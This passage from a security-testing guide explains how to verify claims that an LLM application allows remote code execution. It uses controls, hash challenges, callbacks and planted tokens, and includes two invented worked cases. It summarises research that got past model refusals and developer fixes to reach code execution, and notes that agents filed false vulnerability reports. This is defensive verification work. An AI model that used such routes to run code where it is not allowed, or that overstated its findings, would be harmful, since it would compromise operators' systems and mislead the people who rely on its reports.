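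To test for a parser flaw, the owner should put a monitor in the process that parses the model's output, then replay the model's raw text through it. A replay that starts from the parsed tool call would skip the vulnerable step.

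## The full sequence of checks, worked through on two claims

LLMSmith, the system that Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, tests an application in stages. The first four are useful for verifying a claim:

1. Basic use: LLMSmith asks for something simple, such as a small sum, to see whether the application works at all.
2. Screening for fabrication: it asks the three questions about a hash, an encoded text and a long calculation.
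3. Harmless command: it asks the application to run an ordinary system command, such as `ls`, and checks the output.
4. Network access: it asks for a command that contacts the researchers' server, and watches for the connection.

The later stages are attempts to take lasting control of the server, and they measure how much damage an attacker could do. A verifier doesn't need them because the first four stages already show whether a command ran.

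### Results on 51 applications

Liu and colleagues tested 51 public web applications, 24 with source code available and 27 without. They demonstrated RCE in 16 of them. In one more, they demonstrated SQL injection, in which input changes a database query. They had to get past model refusals or code restrictions first in nine of the 16 RCE cases. All 16 applications also contacted the researchers' server, which is better evidence than a list of files.

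| Outcome | With source code | Without source code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| SQL injection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The application broke down | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| The application could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| The application restricted what users could ask | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The code ran only in the user's browser | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other reasons, such as usage limits | 1 | 5 | 6 |

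The attacks succeeded on 58.3% of the applications with available source code (14 of 24) and 11.1% of those without (3 of 27). Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to attackers being able to read the code. But they chose the first group because its code called functions they already knew to be vulnerable, and found the second by searching app markets for keywords. Applications in the first group were therefore much more likely to contain a flaw, so the two rates don't show how much access to the code helps.

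The 34 failures don't mean that all 34 applications were safe. Twelve couldn't run code or ran it only in the browser, which is a good reason to expect no RCE on the server. The 13 that broke down might have been vulnerable when working.

*AgentLens* (2026) describes a more recent system that begins with the source code. The system lists possible paths from outside input to a dangerous operation, then counts a vulnerability only if running the agent produces a concrete security violation. In five open-source coding agents, it listed about 70 paths and validated 44 vulnerabilities.

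### OWASP's order of testing

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends eight steps for a full security test: define the scope, understand the system, identify threats, design attack scenarios, run the tests, assess the risks, plan the repairs, and retest. LLMSmith's stages all fit within the fifth step, running the tests. OWASP's order helps because testers learn what the system is for before they attack it. Otherwise, they can't tell an intended sandbox from a vulnerability.

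However, the eight steps don't include a check for fabricated output. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for hallucinations and for plugins that exceed their boundaries, and a claim of RCE can involve both problems. A verifier therefore needs to consider purpose early, as OWASP does, and also screen early for fabrication, as LLMSmith does.

### The nine steps

1. Permission: the tester gets written consent from every owner involved and asks what code users are allowed to run, and where.
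2. Clean reproduction: the verifier repeats the reported messages from their own computer, in a new conversation and with a new account.
3. Control run: the verifier repeats the test with the tools disabled. For callbacks, the control only mentions an address.
4. Computed challenge: the verifier asks for the result of hashing a new random string 10,000 times.
5. Delay: the verifier runs the twelve-run test with four requested delays.
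6. Callback: the verifier asks for a program that contacts an address containing computed digits.
7. Location: the owner plants a different token in each place where the code might have run.
8. Repetition: the verifier runs the test a number of times fixed in advance and counts every result.
9. Internal confirmation: the owner traces the random string through the logs and the suspected sink, then replays the recorded tool call.

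This order suits a verifier who starts with access only to a chat window. An owner with good monitoring can skip from the second step to the ninth, because one complete trace may settle the claim.

The next table shows which explanations each result rules out. The explanations are A (nothing ran), B (code ran in the tester's browser), C (code ran in a sandbox provided for it), D (another tool caused the effect) and E (code ran where the tester's input should not reach).

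| Result | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The reported output appears again in a clean run | None | A, B, C, D, E |
| The repeated hash is correct, and the control without tools failed | A, and in practice D | B, C, E |
| Response time rises by one second per second requested, and controls exclude other causes | A | B, C, D, E |
| A callback with the computed digits arrives from an address that isn't the tester's | A, B | C, D, E |
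| The answer uses a token from the sandbox provided for this user, and no other tool could have read it | A, B, D, E | C |
| The answer uses a token from outside any permitted area, and no other tool could have read it | A, B, C, D | E |
| The test succeeds in eight runs out of ten | None | Whatever the other results left |
| A working monitor records no execution on any of the application's machines, and the logs show no tool call | C, D, E | A, B |
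| A trace shows the tester's text running as code in the application's own process, where users may not run code | A, B, C, D | E |

Some checks will fail or be impossible to run. The verifier can then do the following:

| Step | If it fails | If nobody can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Stop | Stop |
| Clean reproduction | Ask for the whole conversation and the account settings, then try again | Ask the owner to find the original conversation in the logs |
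| Control run | If the model gives the right hash without tools, find out how before using the challenge. If an address that was only mentioned receives a request, find out what sent it | Test the same model through its provider, and rely on the 10,000 rounds |
| Computed challenge | Read the tool calls, correct any mistakes and use a new string, then continue to the callback | Continue to the delay and the callback |
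| Delay | Look for time limits and background jobs | Continue to the callback |
| Callback | Have the owner send a request from the same environment | Continue to the planted tokens |
| Location | Record that code ran in an unknown place, and don't call it RCE | Ask the owner for an internal trace |
| Repetition | Replay the recorded tool call, if there is one | Report the number of runs made |
| Internal confirmation | Check that the monitor records a harmless test expression | Base the verdict on the outside tests alone |

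An agent with its own shell needs another control, because a command may run through that shell instead of the suspected flaw. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) tested skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. The researchers reran every successful attack in the same container, with and without a shell. They attributed the effect to the agent's shell if it appeared only with the shell, and to a flaw in the skill if it persisted without one.

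### First claim: a shop assistant that prints a user name

Both claims below are invented. In the first, a reporter sends a furniture shop a screenshot of its chat assistant. The reporter had asked the assistant for the output of `id`, and it replied with the usual output for the user `www-data`. The assistant's only tool looks up orders, and the shop's security engineer has permission to test the assistant.

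The engineer sends the reported message in five new conversations and gets the same line in four, so the reporter was telling the truth about what the assistant wrote. The engineer then removes the order tool and again gets the line in four of five. Since the assistant prints the line just as often when it has no tools, the line is not evidence that a command ran.

For the computed challenge, the correct answer is `a81c5f09e2d7`, but the assistant replies `4e7b90c2d31f`. The engineer sends the same string in another conversation and gets `c05d8e17b4a6`. A program that hashed the wrong text, perhaps with an extra line break, would have returned the same wrong answer both times. Four more challenges with new strings also fail.

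The delay test gives these averages:

| Requested delay | Average response time |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.2 s |
| 5 s | 6.9 s |
| 10 s | 5.8 s |
| 15 s | 6.7 s |

The slope is 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the requested pauses had no measurable effect on the response time. A command could still have run in the background, so the engineer also tries a callback. No callback arrives, although a request the engineer sends directly from the application's server gets through.

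The logs show no tool call in any of these conversations. Monitors in the application and its tool-call parser record a harmless test expression but nothing that contains the challenge strings. The chat page displays replies as plain text, so no script ran in the browser either. This leaves only explanation A, so the engineer refutes the claim.

Without the logs and monitors, the engineer could have concluded only that the reporter had not shown RCE, because the outside tests would also have failed if the application had a real sink but the model never wrote the call that reaches it.

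### Second claim: a spreadsheet assistant that runs Python

A software company sells an assistant that analyses customers' spreadsheets. A tester with permission gets it to run a short Python program and reports RCE. The company and the tester then go through the checks together:

| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reproduction | Program output in 5 of 5 new conversations | The assistant reliably produces the output |
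| Control run without the Python tool | Correct hash in 0 of 5 runs | The model is not calculating the hash itself |
| Computed challenge | Correct hash in 5 of 5 runs | A program ran |
| Delay | Averages of 9.1, 14.4, 19.0 and 24.9 s, a slope of 1.04 | The program waited as requested |
| Callback | None in 3 attempts, and the company's own request from the sandbox also fails | The sandbox has no internet access |
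| Token in the sandbox | Correct answer in 10 of 10 runs | The program ran in the sandbox |
| Token on the application's server | "File not found" in 10 of 10 runs | The program could not read the server's file |
| Internal trace | Execution events in the sandbox only | The trace agrees with the tokens |

According to the company's documentation, customers can run Python on their spreadsheets. The program ran for a customer in the place the company provided for it, so this is explanation C.

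This would be a vulnerability if the assistant returned the correct answer for the server's token, say `18f3d06ba95c`. The program would then have read a secret from outside the sandbox. If the assistant had no other tool that could have read the file, the company would have confirmed a sandbox escape, even if it happened in only one run out of ten.

Before accepting that result, the company should check that nobody copied the server's token into the sandbox by mistake. *Antiproof* (2026) describes an automatic system that accepts a proof of code execution only if it returns a planted secret. The researchers still reviewed every test environment by hand to make sure a proof couldn't obtain the secret more easily.

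### Why plausible output barely changes the estimate

Suppose 900 people each report RCE in a different application, and 100 of them are right. The starting estimate for any one claim is then 11.1%. This matches Liu and colleagues' success rate without source code, but their 27 applications were not a sample of bug reports, so a company should use its own records if it has them. The other numbers in this table are also illustrative.

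| Evidence so far | True claims with this evidence | False claims with this evidence | Chance that such a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| Plausible command output | 90 | 640 | 12.3% |
| A correct repeated hash as well | 81 | 64 | 55.9% |
| A correct answer using the server's token as well | 65 | 1 | 98.5% |

Plausible output hardly changes the estimate because 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones include it. Requiring the correct hash helps much more, since it removes nearly all the claims in which nothing ran. The 64 false claims that remain come from applications that run code in a browser or an intended sandbox, and requiring another hash would not remove them. Requiring the server's token removes all but one, which remains because the owner put the token in the wrong place.

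Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, measured similarly weak evidence from test scripts for known software flaws. Many of these scripts print a message when they appear to succeed. Their own checks reported success in 60% of the cases where the flaw was present and 55% of the cases where it wasn't. If the same rates applied to the 900 claims, 60 true claims and 440 false ones would include this evidence, and the estimate would rise only from 11.1% to 12.0%.

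### Checks that share a weakness

A reporter might send the output of 20 commands instead of one. This usually adds little evidence, because a model that can invent the output of `id` can usually invent the output of `ls` and `uname` too. In the table, one plausible output multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.125 (90% divided by 80%), which raises the estimate from 11% to about 12%. If every false claim with one plausible output would also have the other 19, the estimate stays near 12%. If the 20 outputs were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 1.125^20, or about 10.5, and raise the estimate from 11% to 57%.

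Better checks can have the same problem. Among claims with plausible output, 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones pass the computed challenge, so a pass multiplies the odds by nine. If a verifier assumed that the delay test and the callback each multiplied the odds by another nine, the estimate would reach 99%. But a program in a sandbox with internet access can calculate the hash, wait and send the callback. If the 64 remaining false claims all come from such sandboxes, they pass all three checks, and the estimate stays at about 56%. The verifier needs to find out where the code ran, because a fourth test of whether it ran would barely change the estimate.

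The parts of an automated testing system often share weaknesses. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (*Beyond Static Guarantees*, 2026) used one AI agent to look for flaws in Python files and another to test those flaws by running exploits. They required evidence from a running program before marking a flaw as confirmed, which is a real safeguard. But both agents used the same small OpenAI model. Each agent ran five times and took a majority vote, which reduces random errors but not errors the model repeats every time.

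In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications after testing each vulnerability on a local copy of the application. The researchers still found many false positives when they checked by hand. Some of the flaws could be exploited only in a test environment, and the agents had set up the local copies themselves. A person or system other than the one making the claim should therefore set up the target.

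A separate system should also judge the answers. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a checker that plants secret values in the target and tells the testing agent only whether its evidence matches. A separate listener watches for code execution, and the agent can't send it a false signal because it has no access to the listener's ports.

Companies that use an agent to verify reports can test it with misleading evidence. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a target's responses to penetration-testing agents and paired each altered run with an unaltered one. This let them trace how a false response affected the agent's later actions and final report. A company could similarly give its agent the shop assistant's `www-data` line and check that the agent doesn't confirm RCE.

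The system in *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) sorts observations into confirming, suggestive and neutral, and declares an exploit successful only if at least one observation is confirming. For a claim of RCE, the confirming observation should be a token from outside the permitted area or a trace from the sink. Plausible output is at best suggestive, so no amount of it is enough to confirm the claim.

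### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Refuted | Records show that something other than the claimed execution produced the effect |
| Not shown | The tests neither establish the claimed execution nor explain the effect in another way |
| Intended execution | Code ran, and the person who supplied it was allowed to run it there |
| Confirmed vulnerability | Code ran where the person who supplied it was not allowed to run it |

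Verifiers most often confuse the first two. *Antiproof* points out that a rejected proof shows only that this proof failed to demonstrate the flaw, not that the flaw is absent. A correct test can also miss a real success. In one of Chen's cases, a well-known flaw in the logging library Log4j was triggered and the test code ran, but the script reported failure because it looked for a file that the code never created.

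"Refuted" applies only to the reported claim, not to the whole application. The engineer at the furniture shop showed that the reported message ran no command, but another message might still reach a flaw. The RCE claim is also refuted if explanation B or D is correct, although the problem that explanation describes may still need a report.

A verdict of "not shown" should come with a reason and a next step. For example, an outside tester might write that the computed challenge succeeded, that it is unknown where the code ran, and that the owner could settle this by planting two tokens. If the owner refuses to help, the verdict stays "not shown", and the tester shouldn't try to break out of a sandbox to improve it.

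### What a reproducible report contains

Another engineer should be able to repeat the test from the report without asking the tester anything. The report should include:

- the permission, the scope, and the name and version of the application
- the model, settings, tools, account type and memory setting, as far as the tester knows them
- every message in order, including those sent before the successful one
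- the random strings, the expected answers and the method of calculating them
- the result of every run, including failures and control runs, with times and conversation IDs
- the raw callback log, the recorded tool call and the trace, if they exist
- the place where the code ran, the boundary it crossed and the access it gained
- the checks that the tester could not run
- any files or tokens left behind, and who will remove them

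OWASP AI Exchange also calls for reproduction rates instead of a single pass or fail, and treats untested areas as findings. For example, a tester who reports a missing callback should state whether anyone checked the sandbox's internet access.

The summary should state the result without exaggeration. For the spreadsheet assistant, it could read: "Python supplied by a customer ran in the customer sandbox in 10 of 10 runs. It did not read the token on the application server in any of 10 runs. The verdict is intended execution." For a confirmed flaw in an agent, the tester can add a standard category, such as ASI05, OWASP's (2025) code for unexpected code execution. The label helps a company sort its reports, but it isn't evidence that the flaw exists.

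The report should also name the exact flaw the test is meant to trigger. In 58 of the 102 cases Chen examined, the vulnerability number in the script differed from the one on its folder. Some of these scripts actually tested a different flaw, so a successful run would have confirmed the wrong claim.

Many people may read the report, so the owner should replace the planted tokens after the test.

### Retesting after a fix

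A retest has to compare the old version with the fixed one. If the test fails on the fixed version, the fix may have worked, or the test may have stopped working for some other reason. The owner can separate these possibilities as follows:

1. Run the original test on a copy of the old version, to confirm that it still succeeds there.
2. Run it on the fixed version with the same model, settings and number of runs.
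3. Replay the recorded tool call on both versions, with a new random string each time.
4. Send an ordinary request to the fixed version, to check that the feature still works.
5. Try other inputs that reach the same sink.

The comparison can also expose a bad test. Chen ran 30 apparently successful scripts on versions of the software that were supposed to contain the fix, and 20 still reported success. One script for a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, crashed the old version as expected, but it also crashed the fixed version. The script never triggered the flaw; it caused both crashes by passing an empty value to a function that could crash in any version.

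The figure of 20 probably overstates the number of bad scripts. For some old systems, the software sources Chen used no longer supplied the fix, so the "fixed" version may still have been vulnerable. An owner should therefore confirm that the repaired code is running before blaming the test or the fix.

Chen also checked 19 of the audited scripts with harmless input, and seven reported success. An owner can look for the same mistake by sending the fixed application a request that contains no code. If the test still reports RCE, it is responding to something other than code execution.

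If the original prompt rarely worked, ten failed attempts after a fix are weak evidence that the fix works, so the owner should give the replay more weight than those attempts.

The fifth step would have helped in one of LLMSmith's cases. Liu and colleagues reported an RCE flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, and later bypassed the developers' fix by going through another library. Some application developers added protections within two hours of receiving a report from the team. A quick response helps users, but a fix written that fast especially needs testing with other inputs.

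The owner should keep the old version, the recorded call and the expected results, and rerun the test before each new release. A change to the tools or the sandbox could reopen a route that the fix closed, even if nobody touches the repaired code.
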